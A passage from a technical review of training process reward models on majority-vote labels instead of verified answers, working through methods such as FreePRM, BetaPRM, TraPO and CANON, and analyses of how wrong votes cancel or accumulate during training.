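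To absorb the noise, the PRM divides its score for each step among three classes: right ($p^r$), wrong ($p^w$) and an uncertain "buffer" ($p^b$). The three add up to 1. For a step marked correct, the loss is

$$-\log(p^r + \beta\,p^b)$$

where $\beta$ is a random switch that equals 1 with probability $p^b$ and 0 otherwise. For a step marked incorrect, $p^w$ takes the place of $p^r$. Suppose a step marked correct has scores of 0.2 for right, 0.2 for wrong and 0.6 for the buffer. The loss is 0.22 with the switch on and 1.61 with it off, or about 0.78 on average. Without a buffer, a score of 0.2 for right would always cost 1.61, so a doubtful mark has less effect.

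The random switch should stop the PRM from putting everything in the buffer. The paper offers a proof that it does, but the average loss approaches 0 as $p^b$ approaches 1, so the experiments are better evidence. In tests with 20% of the data, adding the switch raised the F1 score from 28.5 to 34.3.

The treatment of the last step mattered more. That step has no buffer, and tripling its weight in the loss raised the score from 34.3 to 49.1. A weight of 5 gave only 35.9, so the result is sensitive to this setting. With all the data, *FreePRM* reached 53.0, compared with 28.9 for a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd continuation labels for the same data.

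Flawed solutions with correct answers remain a risk despite the buffer. *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, which also trains a PRM from final outcomes, tested this by replacing some correct solutions with flawed ones still labeled "correct". The ProcessBench score tended to fall as the share of replacements rose.

A developer could mark solutions by whether they agree with the consensus answer. The buffer might then absorb some wrong marks on early steps. But if the vote is wrong, the last step of every solution that agrees with it is marked correct, with triple weight and no buffer, so the method is strictest where the label is certain to be wrong. *FreePRM* therefore needs a trusted vote as well.

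### Treating labels as counts

The remaining remedy deals only with chance. Six successes in 8 and 12 in 16 both give a soft label of 0.75, though the second is better evidence. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the PRM learns from the number of successes *k* out of *N* continuations. For each step, this model, called BetaPRM, predicts a success probability $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which expresses how certain the prediction is. The two numbers define a beta distribution, a curve over the possible prefix values, with $\alpha = \mu\kappa$ and $\beta = (1-\mu)\kappa$. The probability of seeing *k* successes is then

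$$P(k) = \binom{N}{k}\frac{B(k+\alpha,\;N-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where *B* is the beta function and $\beta$ is now a parameter of the curve. The main part of the loss is $-\log P(k)$.

Suppose BetaPRM predicts $\mu = 0.5$ and the completer succeeds in 2 of 16 continuations. If $\kappa$ is very large, meaning the prediction is confident, this result has a probability of about 0.2% and the loss is 6.3. If $\kappa = 2$, every count from 0 to 16 is equally likely and the loss is 2.8. If 8 continuations succeed instead, the loss is 1.6 for the confident prediction and still 2.8 for $\kappa = 2$. BetaPRM therefore learns to make confident predictions only where they match the counts, and an unlucky sample shifts an uncertain prediction less than a confident one.

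The team tested BetaPRM with four base models on problems with images. In best-of-16 selection, BetaPRM beat a PRM trained on ordinary soft labels by 1.29 to 3.37 points on average. Part of this gain may come from the selection rule, which penalises solutions with many uncertain steps. The overall F1 score for error detection changed by only −0.57 to +1.16 points. This is consistent with much of the disagreement with human labels coming from repairs and failures, which a better treatment of chance cannot remove.

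The method works unchanged with a consensus answer because it only requires counting the continuations that reach a fixed target. It can't detect a wrong target, because the counts for the mistaken step would then look as consistent as those for a correct step.

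## Do wrong votes cancel out across problems, or build up over rounds?

Wrong votes on different problems largely cancel out in a big training batch if their errors are unrelated. They build up when the errors push the model in the same direction, and can also build up when a model trains on its own votes over many rounds. The evidence comes from training that rewards whole answers, so applying it to PRMs requires some inference.

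### Random flips keep the steps in order

Consider first a PRM whose labels contain only random errors. Suppose a step has a gold prefix value of *v*, so its label should be 1 with probability *v* and 0 otherwise. Now flip a fraction *e* of all labels at random, whatever the step. A label ends up as 1 if it was 1 and stayed the same, or if it was 0 and flipped. The expected label is therefore

$$(1-e)\,v + e\,(1-v) = e + (1-2e)\,v$$

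With enough data, a PRM trained with cross-entropy loss learns this average. If *e* is below one half, the average rises with *v*, so better steps still get higher scores. The same formula holds for soft labels if a flip replaces a label *y* with 1 − *y*.

| Labels flipped | Correct count (*v* = 7/8) | Slip (*v* = 1/8) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.725 | 0.275 | 0.45 |
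| 30% | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.425 | 0.575 | −0.15 |

If fewer than 50% of labels are flipped, the flips move the scores towards 0.5 without changing their order. A score of 0.5 stays the same, so a PRM with that cut-off would still mark the same first error. Best-of-N also picks the same solution if it compares the lowest step scores, but multiplying the scores can change its choice. For example, a solution with step scores of 1 and 0.45 has a product of 0.45, and one with two scores of 0.68 has a product of 0.46. With 20% flips, the products become 0.376 and 0.370, so best-of-N picks the first solution instead of the second.

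Flipped labels mainly increase the amount of data needed. They multiply the gap by 1 − 2*e*, so the number of labels needed to detect it grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2*e*)². That is about 3 times as many labels when 20% are flipped, 6 times at 30% and 100 times at 45%.

### Wrong votes cluster on hard problems

When a problem has only two possible answers, a wrong vote flips all its labels. The formula would still apply if wrong votes were equally likely on every problem, but they are more common on hard ones. The table shows the expected labels for the earlier dataset of 100 easy and 100 hard problems, before any filtering, if every problem has two possible answers.

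| Problems | Wrong votes | Step with *v* = 7/8 | Step with *v* = 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Hard | 60% | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| All | 35% | 0.61 | 0.39 |

A PRM that can't distinguish hard problems from easy ones learns the last row and ranks the steps correctly on every problem. If it can distinguish them, it learns the first two rows and ranks the steps of hard problems in the wrong order. A more capable PRM could therefore do worse on the problems where the votes are least reliable. Error rates can exceed one half; *TTRL* reported 63% for AIME 2024.

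The chance of a flip also depends on the step, because a slip is most common in the problems where it wins the vote. In the earlier example of ten counting problems, the three with a wrong consensus contain 18% of the correct counts but 43% of the slips. The correct count keeps the higher average label as long as these two percentages add up to less than 100%.

However, the limit of one half assumes that a wrong vote reverses every label. If solutions scatter over many answers, a wrong vote may instead give most prefixes a low label, whatever their value. If the average label under a wrong vote is a constant *u*, the expected label is (1 − *e*)*v* + *eu*, which rises with *v* for any *e* below 1. Real data probably lies between these extremes, so a developer can't predict from the error rate alone whether the labels will still rank prefixes correctly.

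### Votes and gold answers give similar updates

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) studies how wrong votes combine in reinforcement learning. The researchers rewarded whole solutions for their final answers and did not train a PRM. Their main experiment compared two runs on the same problems, one rewarding solutions that matched the gold answer and the other rewarding solutions that matched the majority answer. In each training step, Qwen3-4B-Base wrote 16 solutions to each of 256 problems.

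The rewards for one problem produce a gradient, which is a direction in which to change the model's parameters. Training adds the gradients of all the problems in the batch and makes one update. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so its output on each one changes mostly because of the other problems' gradients. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem.

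To compare the two rewards fairly, the team computed both updates from the same solutions. They measured agreement with the cosine, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Even two gold updates from different problems do not match perfectly, because each batch is only a sample. The team therefore split the problems into halves and measured three cosines: *X* between a vote update and a gold update, *Y* between two gold updates, and *Z* between two vote updates. The corrected cosine removes the sampling noise:

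$$c = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

It estimates how well the updates would agree with an unlimited number of problems. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

| Model | Gold and gold (*Y*) | Vote and gold (*X*) | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
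| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

On all five models, the expected vote update points in the gold direction within the margin of error, although the votes were often wrong. In the first step of the gold run, for instance, the majority answer was correct on only 34% of the problems. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote update would still have increased the expected gold reward on 82% of the 76 problems in the comparison that had a wrong majority answer, almost entirely because of what the model learned from the other problems.

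### Only coherent errors survive a large batch

Wilson and colleagues explain this by splitting the vote update into a part along the gold update and a part perpendicular to it. If the first part is too small, training only slows down. The second part, which they call misdirection, sends training the wrong way.

Let *R* be the size of the misdirection relative to the gold update, *n* the number of problems in the batch, and *e* the share with a wrong vote. Let *k* be the typical size of one wrong vote's error relative to one gold gradient. Finally, let $\rho_E$ be the average alignment between the errors of different problems and $\rho_G$ the average alignment between their gold gradients. An alignment of 0 means that there is no shared direction. The team proves that

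$$R^2 = e\,k^2\,\frac{1+(en-1)\,\rho_E}{1+(n-1)\,\rho_G}$$

If $\rho_E = 0$, the sum of the errors grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. The gold gradients share a direction, so in a large batch their sum grows in proportion to *n*, and the misdirection vanishes as the batch grows, whatever the error rate. If $\rho_E$ is positive, the errors also share a direction, and *R* never falls below about $e\,k\sqrt{\rho_E/\rho_G}$.

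For example, suppose 30% of the votes are wrong, *k* = 1 and $\rho_G = 0.02$.

| Problems in the batch | *R* with unrelated errors ($\rho_E = 0$) | *R* with coherent errors ($\rho_E = 0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The vote's measured errors were close to unrelated across problems. In Qwen3-4B-Base, gold gradients had an average alignment of 0.022 on problems with a correct majority and 0.0066 on problems with a wrong one. The errors had alignments of 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for a random reward. The shared gold direction began to dominate at roughly 40 to 50 problems, well below the 256 in a training batch.

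The team also proves that flipping gold rewards at random with probability *e* shrinks the expected update to 1 − 2*e* of its size without changing its direction. Random flips shrink the gaps between a PRM's scores by the same factor. To test the role of coherence, the team flipped similar shares of the gold rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, either at random or by a shared rule that flipped the rewards of the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones.

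| Rewards flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| about 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| about 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Random flips left the direction of the update intact, though the estimate at 30% was too noisy for a confidence interval. With the shared rule, flipping 30% of the rewards was enough to turn the update slightly away from gold. The majority vote gave the wrong reward to only 7.5% of this model's solutions, so the results at 20% and 30% show the effect of random errors, not of votes with that error rate.

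The comparison also leaves out problems on which all 16 solutions are right or all are wrong, because gold rewards give no gradient there. These include the hardest problems, where no solution is correct and the vote can only be wrong. When the team added the omitted problems back for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine was 0.985, and its interval still contained 1. But the misdirection in the batch rose from 43% to 75% of the size of the gold update.

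### Gold rewards still produce a better model

Matching directions at each step did not lead to equally good models. After 20 steps, the accuracy of single solutions on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with gold answers. The accuracy of a 64-solution majority vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with gold answers. The second result matters more for labelling, because a developer who trained the model on its own votes and then held a new vote would get only slightly better targets.

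Some wrong majority answers became correct after training on votes. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start, and 13 of these had a correct one after 20 training steps. Only 3 of the other 68 changed from right to wrong. The model did not train on these problems, so the corrections must have come from what it learned on other problems.

Small errors that persist from step to step may explain part of the remaining gap. Over nine training steps, the vote's errors at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.030, far below the 0.400 for gold gradients but clearly above the 0.001 for a random reward. The errors also accumulated slightly faster than a random walk. Doubling the batch did not clearly close the gap, which is what we would expect if accumulated errors caused it rather than too small a batch.

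The training evidence is also limited. Wilson and colleagues trained only Qwen3-4B-Base, for at most 26 steps. Other researchers have found that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

### What may carry over to a PRM

The algebra of the proposition applies to any training that adds up gradients. Let $z_t$ be the PRM's raw output for step *t*, before a logistic function turns it into the score $r_t$. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is $(r_t - y_t)\nabla z_t$, where $\nabla z_t$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the output. Replacing the gold label with the consensus label changes the gradient by

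$$(y_t^{\text{gold}} - y_t^{\text{consensus}})\,\nabla z_t$$

These changes add up across problems in the same way, so errors should cancel when they are unrelated but not when they push in the same direction. Nobody appears to have measured how closely the errors in consensus step labels align, but there are reasons to expect them to align more than in policy training.

A PRM has to learn to recognize mistakes, but if a mistake is common across many problems and wins the vote on most of them, the wrong labels all train the PRM to score it highly. Wilson and colleagues themselves expect voting to fail when the same misconception affects many problems.

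Step labels from the same problem share one vote, so a batch of 128 solutions, with 8 for each of 16 problems, has only 16 separate votes. Including solutions from more problems in each batch would give the errors a better chance to cancel.

Repeating the data could also matter. The policy training covered at most 6,656 of about 29,000 problems, so it probably never repeated one. Training a PRM for several passes over a fixed dataset repeats the same wrong labels, so their errors push the model in much the same direction on each pass.

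An appendix to the same work is relevant to labels that a developer fixes in advance. The team trained a model on majority votes for 20 steps, then relabelled its solutions with the original model's majority answers. These old answers were correct on 33% of the problems, compared with 35% for current votes, but they delivered only 63% of the gold part of the update, compared with 98%. The team links the difference to the trained model increasingly concentrating on its own most common answers.

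This need not be a problem for a PRM if the same version of the model generates both the votes and the solutions to be labelled. It becomes a problem if the developer later reuses the old consensus answers to label solutions from an improved model. It is then safer to take a new vote.

Errors can also become aligned across problems after PRM training, if the PRM's scores are used as rewards. When Wilson and colleagues replaced the vote with an existing reward model, its errors had an average alignment of 0.054, compared with 0.0003 for the vote. The corrected cosine was still 0.982, but its interval lay below 1. A learned reward model tends to give higher scores to the same kinds of solution on every problem, and a PRM could do the same even if its label errors were unrelated.

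### How a popular wrong answer gains votes

When a model trains on its own votes, each round changes the next vote. He and colleagues call this a "rich-get-richer" dynamic. If *p* is the share of solutions that give the majority answer, a full round of optimisation would change it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,\exp(1/\beta)}{p\,\exp(1/\beta) + 1 - p}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous model. In other words, the odds of the majority answer are multiplied by $\exp(1/\beta)$. Real updates go only part of the way. If the majority answer never changes and every update increases its share, *p* approaches 1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

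The same multiplication applies to the continuations from any prefix, so it also changes the step labels. The table shows the museum example with *q* = 0.7, where the consensus answer is 36, with $\beta = 1$ and full updates. The trained model also serves as the completer.

| Round | Solutions ending in 36 | Label of the correct count | Label of the slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.65 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
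| 1 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.99 |

The vote share for 36 rises from 65% to 97% without any new evidence that 36 is correct. A filter that requires a share of at least 80% would reject 36 at the start and accept it after one round.

The gap between the two labels also shrinks, from 0.75 to 0.25, and this happens even when the consensus is right. With 42 as the target, the label for the step with the slip would rise from 0.125 to 0.74, because the completer would learn to reach 42 from almost any step. This would help the completer solve problems but make its labels less useful for finding mistakes. A developer could avoid this by keeping the original model as the completer.

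The correct answer may become too rare to recover. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how majority votes reinforce wrong behaviour once the consensus is corrupted.

### Long training runs can collapse

In longer experiments, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority-vote rewards on DAPO-17k and compared it with the same model trained on gold answers. At first, the model trained on votes did as well as the one trained on gold answers, or better, on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. Later, its solutions agreed with one another more and more while their accuracy fell. Tuning the training settings delayed this collapse, but even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

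Reward accuracy fell as well. The "lucky hits" that *TTRL* described depend on wrong answers that differ from one another, so once every solution gives the same wrong answer, every reward is wrong. *TRUER* (2026) audited the rewards on MATH-500 and found that continued training on votes did not consistently make them more accurate. Most of the remaining errors were rewards for incorrect solutions.

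He and colleagues found that smaller datasets were safer, even though the model saw each problem more often. They trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest run and only about once in the largest. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more showed rising agreement without rising accuracy. This suggests that repeating problems isn't the cause, although Jiao and colleagues blamed repetition for the plateau in PFPO's label quality.

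They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour much. This fits with the run on 32 problems, which moved the model only about half as far from its starting point as the run on 512. In another run, almost all of the 32 problems had a wrong majority answer from the start. After 100 steps none of the votes was correct, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. Wrong votes on a few problems can therefore leave accuracy on other problems unharmed, as Wilson and colleagues also found. The runs by Wilson and colleagues ended after 26 steps, so they don't contradict a collapse at 1,000.

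The starting model also matters. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems. One experiment comes close to simulating fixed wrong votes: in a set of 2,048 training problems, it replaced some of the gold answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer.

| Models and problems | Effect of the wrong answers |
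|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics and science | gains continued with up to 70% wrong |
| Qwen, graph problems | results degraded from 50% |
| Llama, mathematics and science | results degraded from 50% |

When 30% or less of the problems had corrupted answers, results stayed close to those with clean answers in most settings. But the team chose at random which problems to corrupt, while real wrong votes cluster on hard problems. They also kept only problems that the model solved in some but not all of 16 attempts.

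Replacing all the gold answers with current votes worked much worse. With 1,024 training problems, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved, on mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps as its solutions converged on a single output. The two experiments suggest that the feedback loop does more damage than the wrong answers themselves, but they used different models and amounts of data.

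Rahman and colleagues connect failure to solutions whose steps don't support their final answers. In mathematics, the Llama model produced many correct answers that its steps didn't support. After they trained a Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked reasoning, it improved even with majority-vote rewards. This matters for step labelling too, because if the written steps have little to do with the answer, the success of the continuations is poor evidence of the steps' quality.

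A PRM trained once on a fixed dataset has no such loop, because its scores do not affect the votes. The loop returns if the developer uses the PRM to train the language model, takes majority votes over the improved model's answers, and trains the next PRM on the new labels.

### Mixing in problems with known answers

A few gold answers can stabilize the training. In *TRAPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mix of problems with and without gold answers. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of math problems.

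| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 45,000 problems, majority votes only | 38.2 |
| 1,000 gold problems only | 39.4 |
| 1,000 gold + 3,000 with majority votes | 39.2 |
| 1,000 gold + 3,000 with TraPO | 42.6 |
| 4,000 gold problems only | 43.1 |

Simply adding the voted problems did not help. The TraPO method selects which of them to use. Throughout training, it records the share of correct solutions to each gold problem and the vote share for each problem without a gold answer. After an initial period of training on gold problems only, it uses the voted problems whose records most resemble the average record of the trusted problems.

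TraPO also worked with more data. Trained on 4,000 gold problems and 12,000 others, it scored 45.6%, compared with 45.5% for training on 45,000 gold problems. The team claims that TraPO wins on every benchmark, but in its own results TraPO is slightly behind on AIME 2024 (24.3% against 25.1%) and AMC (60.0% against 62.0%).

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training without gold answers collapsed within tens of steps, while TraPO kept improving. Wilson and colleagues measured a corrected cosine of about 1 for this model, among others, before training, so good agreement at the start does not guarantee a stable run.

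The selection rule can accept a wrong answer that is gaining votes, because its vote share rises just as the success rate on a trusted problem rises while the model learns to solve it. Suppose the trusted problems average 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 over three passes, and a wrong consensus has vote shares of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75. TraPO compares these records by cosine similarity, which here is above 0.999. In the team's data, the problems with the most similar records did have much higher accuracy, so the rule works on average despite such cases.

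For a PRM, gold problems could help in a simpler way. If 60% of the votes on hard problems are wrong and each problem has two possible answers, the labels rank the steps in the wrong order. Replacing a share *g* of these problems with gold-labelled ones lowers the error rate to (1 − *g*) × 60%, which is below half when *g* is more than one sixth (one gold problem for every five others). At the 63% error rate from AIME 2024, *g* would need to be slightly more than a fifth.

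Gold answers can also show where the votes are too unreliable to use. If the consensus is wrong on 60 of 100 hard problems with gold answers, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, small enough to suggest that the true error rate is above one half. If it is wrong on 6 of 10, the standard error is about 15 points, too large to tell. The developer should run this check separately for each level of difficulty.

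## How do models trained on consensus labels compare with those trained on verified answers?

No published study appears to have directly compared PRMs trained on gold step labels with PRMs trained on consensus step labels. In related experiments, models trained on majority votes often do slightly worse than models trained on gold answers, but in most of these experiments the model being trained is the language model that writes the solutions rather than a PRM.

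*ScalePRM* uses ProcessBench to test PRMs trained with and without reference answers, but its labels come from a language model that checks the steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares its PRM with an LLM judge. Neither paper compares PRMs trained on majority-vote continuation labels with PRMs trained on continuation labels from verified answers. The closest evidence is from PFPO, which scored prefixes and used the same problems for gold and voted feedback. Experiments that label only whole solutions are less relevant to that comparison.

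### Code: voted tests win only when there are more of them

Jiao and colleagues trained on the APPS coding problems in two ways. One run scored programs using the tests supplied with APPS, and the other used expected outputs chosen by majority vote among the model's own programs.

Both runs started from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model. The team had already fine-tuned it on GPT-4o's programs that passed the gold tests, so even the voted run had benefited indirectly from those tests.

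The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved with a single program. LiveCodeBench is a second set of programming problems, which the models did not train on.

| Feedback | Tests per training problem | APPS | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after fine-tuning) | – | 15.4 | 22.9 |
| Gold tests, whole programs | 5.16 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| Gold tests, prefixes | 5.16 | 16.9 | 22.9 |
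| Own votes, whole programs | 9.95 | 16.8 | 24.2 |
| Own votes, prefixes | 9.95 | 17.4 | 23.4 |
| Own votes, fewer tests | at most 5.16 | 14.8 | 21.1 |

With prefixes, training on voted tests gave scores 0.5 points higher than training on gold tests on both benchmarks. Jiao and colleagues suspected that this was because there were more voted tests, so they removed voted tests at random until no problem had more voted tests than gold tests. Accuracy then fell below that of the model trained on gold tests, and even below that of the model before this stage of training.

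Extra tests help because they catch more faulty programs. If a bug appears on 20% of inputs, the program has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of passing 5 correct tests, but about an 11% chance of passing 10.

At the first-round validity rate of about 63%, roughly 6.2 of the 9.95 voted tests per problem were correct, still more than the 5.16 gold tests. If the same share was valid after the number of tests was reduced, each problem had at most about 3.2 valid tests, and more than a third of its tests had a wrong expected output.

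A mathematics problem has only one final answer, so a developer can't make up for unreliable votes by adding tests. The run with fewer tests is therefore a better guide to how consensus step labels would perform in mathematics, although even that run had several votes per problem.

The 0.5-point lead could also be chance. APPS has 5,000 test problems, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.5 points. The 2.1-point deficit after the reduction is harder to explain by chance. The training settings also differed. For prefix pairs, the gold run set a lower minimum score for the preferred prefix and required no margin between the two prefixes' scores. It also used an extra loss term to raise the probability of the preferred text.

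The model trained on gold tests did better on the hardest problems. With prefix training, it solved 6.1% of the competition-level APPS problems, while the model trained on majority votes solved 5.4%. On the hard LiveCodeBench problems, the figures were 1.3% and 0.7%. These differences are small, but we would expect them if votes are less reliable on hard problems.

Scoring prefixes rather than whole programs added 0.6 points on APPS with either kind of test. On LiveCodeBench, it made no difference with gold tests and lowered the score by 0.8 points with votes. Prefix scores based on votes can therefore help, but the benefit is small and inconsistent.

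Another run comes closer to isolating the effect of vote quality. It used the same kind of test inputs, but the expected outputs came from votes among GPT-4o's programs and were more often right. The trained model solved 17.9% of the APPS problems and 24.0% of the LiveCodeBench problems, about half a percentage point more than when it was trained on its own votes. On competition-level APPS problems, it solved 7.1%, compared with 5.4%. The team's list of settings omits this run, so other differences may have contributed.

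### Mathematics: no gold answers to compare with

PFPO's mathematics runs used GPT-4o's answers and then the model's own votes, but never gold answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH.

| Training stage | Mathstral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's solutions | 61.4 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o's answers, whole solutions only | 63.0 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o's answers, step-level training | 66.7 | 55.0 |
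| First round of own votes | 67.8 | 55.9 |
| Best round of own votes | 68.6 | 57.8 |

The voted rounds started from the model in the third row, not from the fine-tuned model. Most of Mathstral's improvement therefore came from GPT-4o's answers, which added 5.3 points, while the votes added another 1.9. For Llama, GPT-4o's answers added 1.2 points and five rounds of votes added 2.8, but each of those rounds also included new problems, which may explain part of the gain.

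Step-level training clearly helped Mathstral when GPT-4o supplied the answers, since training on whole solutions alone gave only 63.0%. Jiao and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with majority-vote answers. Their settings list both pairs of whole solutions and pairs of prefixes for Mathstral's first two rounds of training on those answers.

Llama's first round with majority-vote labels seems to have used only prefixes. If so, it is the cleanest test in mathematics of whether consensus step labels can improve a model. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points on MATH, 1.0 on GSM8K and 0.8 on College Math, a set of university-level problems. These gains suggest that the labels contained useful information, but without a comparison run trained on verified answers, we can't tell how much the wrong votes lowered accuracy.

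The team also tried the two kinds of feedback in the opposite order, starting from the same fine-tuned Mathstral. A first round of votes raised accuracy on MATH from 61.4% to 64.6%, while a first round with GPT-4o's answers raised it to 66.7%. The gain from votes was about 60% of the gain from GPT-4o's answers. But the two rounds used different sets of problems, and GPT-4o makes mistakes, scoring 78.7% on MATH.

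Training on votes also helped with problems where the original majority vote was wrong. On 1,580 MATH test problems where the majority answer among 16 solutions from the fine-tuned Mathstral was incorrect, the accuracy of single answers rose from 19.6% to 23.6% after training on GPT-4o's answers, and to 26.7% after two rounds of training on votes. Part of the overall rise is to be expected from any change of model, because the team chose problems on which the original model did poorly.

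### A reward model trained on votes

The reward model that Jiao and colleagues trained on votes used the data from Mathstral's first voted round. In weighted best-of-N, a program adds up its scores for all the solutions that give the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total:

$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward model's score for solution *i* as a whole. If every solution had the same score, this would be an ordinary majority vote.

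The reward model improved on majority voting, especially when there were few solutions, probably because small votes often end in ties. If three solutions to the museum problem end in 42, 36 and 48, the majority vote is a three-way tie and the answer is picked at random. A reward model that scores the solutions 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 picks 42.

A reward model trained on majority votes can therefore improve on voting alone for new problems. But the team did not train a comparison model on verified answers, so the size of any disadvantage from training on votes is unknown.

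### Fine-tuning on solutions that match the vote

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, compared gold and voted answers in a simpler kind of training. They first fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters), each on up to 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Each model then wrote 10 solutions per problem, and the team trained it on those that reached the target answer.

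The experiments used two methods. ReST-EM keeps every solution that matches the target answer. HSIR, the paper's own method, removes repetitive solutions and tries to rescue failed ones by looking for a step that already states the target answer, cutting the solution there, and asking the model for its final answer.

The table gives the average accuracy of the three models after one round. MedQA contains multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

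| Method and dataset | Before the round | Gold answers | Voted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReST-EM, MedQA | 49.9 | 53.7 | 52.2 |
| HSIR, MedQA | 49.9 | 56.1 | 55.2 |
| ReST-EM, GSM8K | 75.0 | 80.6 | 80.4 |
| HSIR, GSM8K | 75.0 | 82.2 | 82.0 |

With ReST-EM, models trained on majority-vote labels scored 66.30% across both datasets, 0.85 points below those trained on verified answers (67.15%). With HSIR, the gap was 0.57 points (68.59% against 69.16%). The gap was larger on MedQA, where the models were less accurate at the start and each question has only four possible answers. Training on majority-vote labels gave worse results in 8 of the 12 combinations of model, method and dataset, better results in 3 and equal results in 1.

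These runs used the same problems and starting models and differed only in the target answer. But Zhong and colleagues trained on whole solutions and did not use the rejected ones. If a correct solution loses the vote, their method leaves it out of training, whereas a PRM trained on consensus step labels would be taught to reject its steps.

Training on majority-vote labels achieved 82% of the gain from training on verified answers with ReST-EM, and 92% with HSIR. But the models had seen only a small set of worked solutions before training on the majority-vote labels, so they may have improved partly from more practice at writing long solutions, whether or not the answers were right.

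### Guidance from a consensus solution

*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* describes CANON, a method that trains a model with word-by-word guidance from a frozen copy of itself. The copy is given a solution with the majority answer, then predicts the next word at each point in the model's own 32 solutions to the problem. Training moves the model's predictions towards the copy's.

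For comparison, the team instead gave the copy a solution that reached the gold answer, sampling up to 512 solutions per problem to find one. They kept the rest of the method the same. The table gives the average accuracy of single solutions from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

| Training problems | Test problems | Before | Consensus solution | Gold solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | AMC | 66.0 | 76.5 | 76.9 |
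| AIME 2024 | AIME 2024 | 32.5 | 44.6 | 48.0 |
| GPQA | GPQA | 43.9 | 54.6 | 62.5 |
| AMC | AIME 2024 | 32.5 | 39.5 | 40.4 |
| AMC | AIME 2025 | 30.1 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| AMC | GPQA | 43.9 | 48.9 | 49.9 |
| 339 mixed problems | AIME 2024 | 32.5 | 41.7 | 42.4 |

In the first three rows, the model trained on the test problems. Gold solutions had an advantage there because the guidance came from correct solutions to those same problems. On new problems, CANON and gold-based training differed by a point or less, although AIME has only 30 problems a year, too few to reveal small differences.

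Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. After training on the 339 mixed problems, the model scored 39.4% on AIME 2024 with majority-vote rewards and 39.0% with gold rewards.

But CANON's success is weak evidence about step labels, because most of its gain came from the text of the consensus solution. Accuracy on AMC rose by 10.5 points when the frozen copy saw the whole solution, but by only 3.5 when it saw just the consensus answer, which is all that a consensus step label uses. A solution with a wrong answer can still contain sound reasoning for the model to learn from, whereas a step label based on that answer has the wrong target.

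The paper also shows why results for right and wrong majority votes should be separated. It pools 1,493 per-problem results from three models, which trained on the test problems, and groups them by whether the majority vote was right before training.

| Vote before training | Results | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, vote share below 50% | 239 | +21.5 |
| Right, vote share 50% or more | 875 | +4.3 |
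| Wrong, vote share below 50% | 338 | +2.6 |
| Wrong, vote share 50% or more | 41 | −3.0 |

The average change over all the results, about +6.5 points, doesn't show the loss in the last row. That group is small here, but it would be larger on a dataset with more shared mistakes. The paper does not give the same breakdown for training on gold solutions, so it doesn't show how much of the loss gold answers would have prevented.

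### The missing head-to-head

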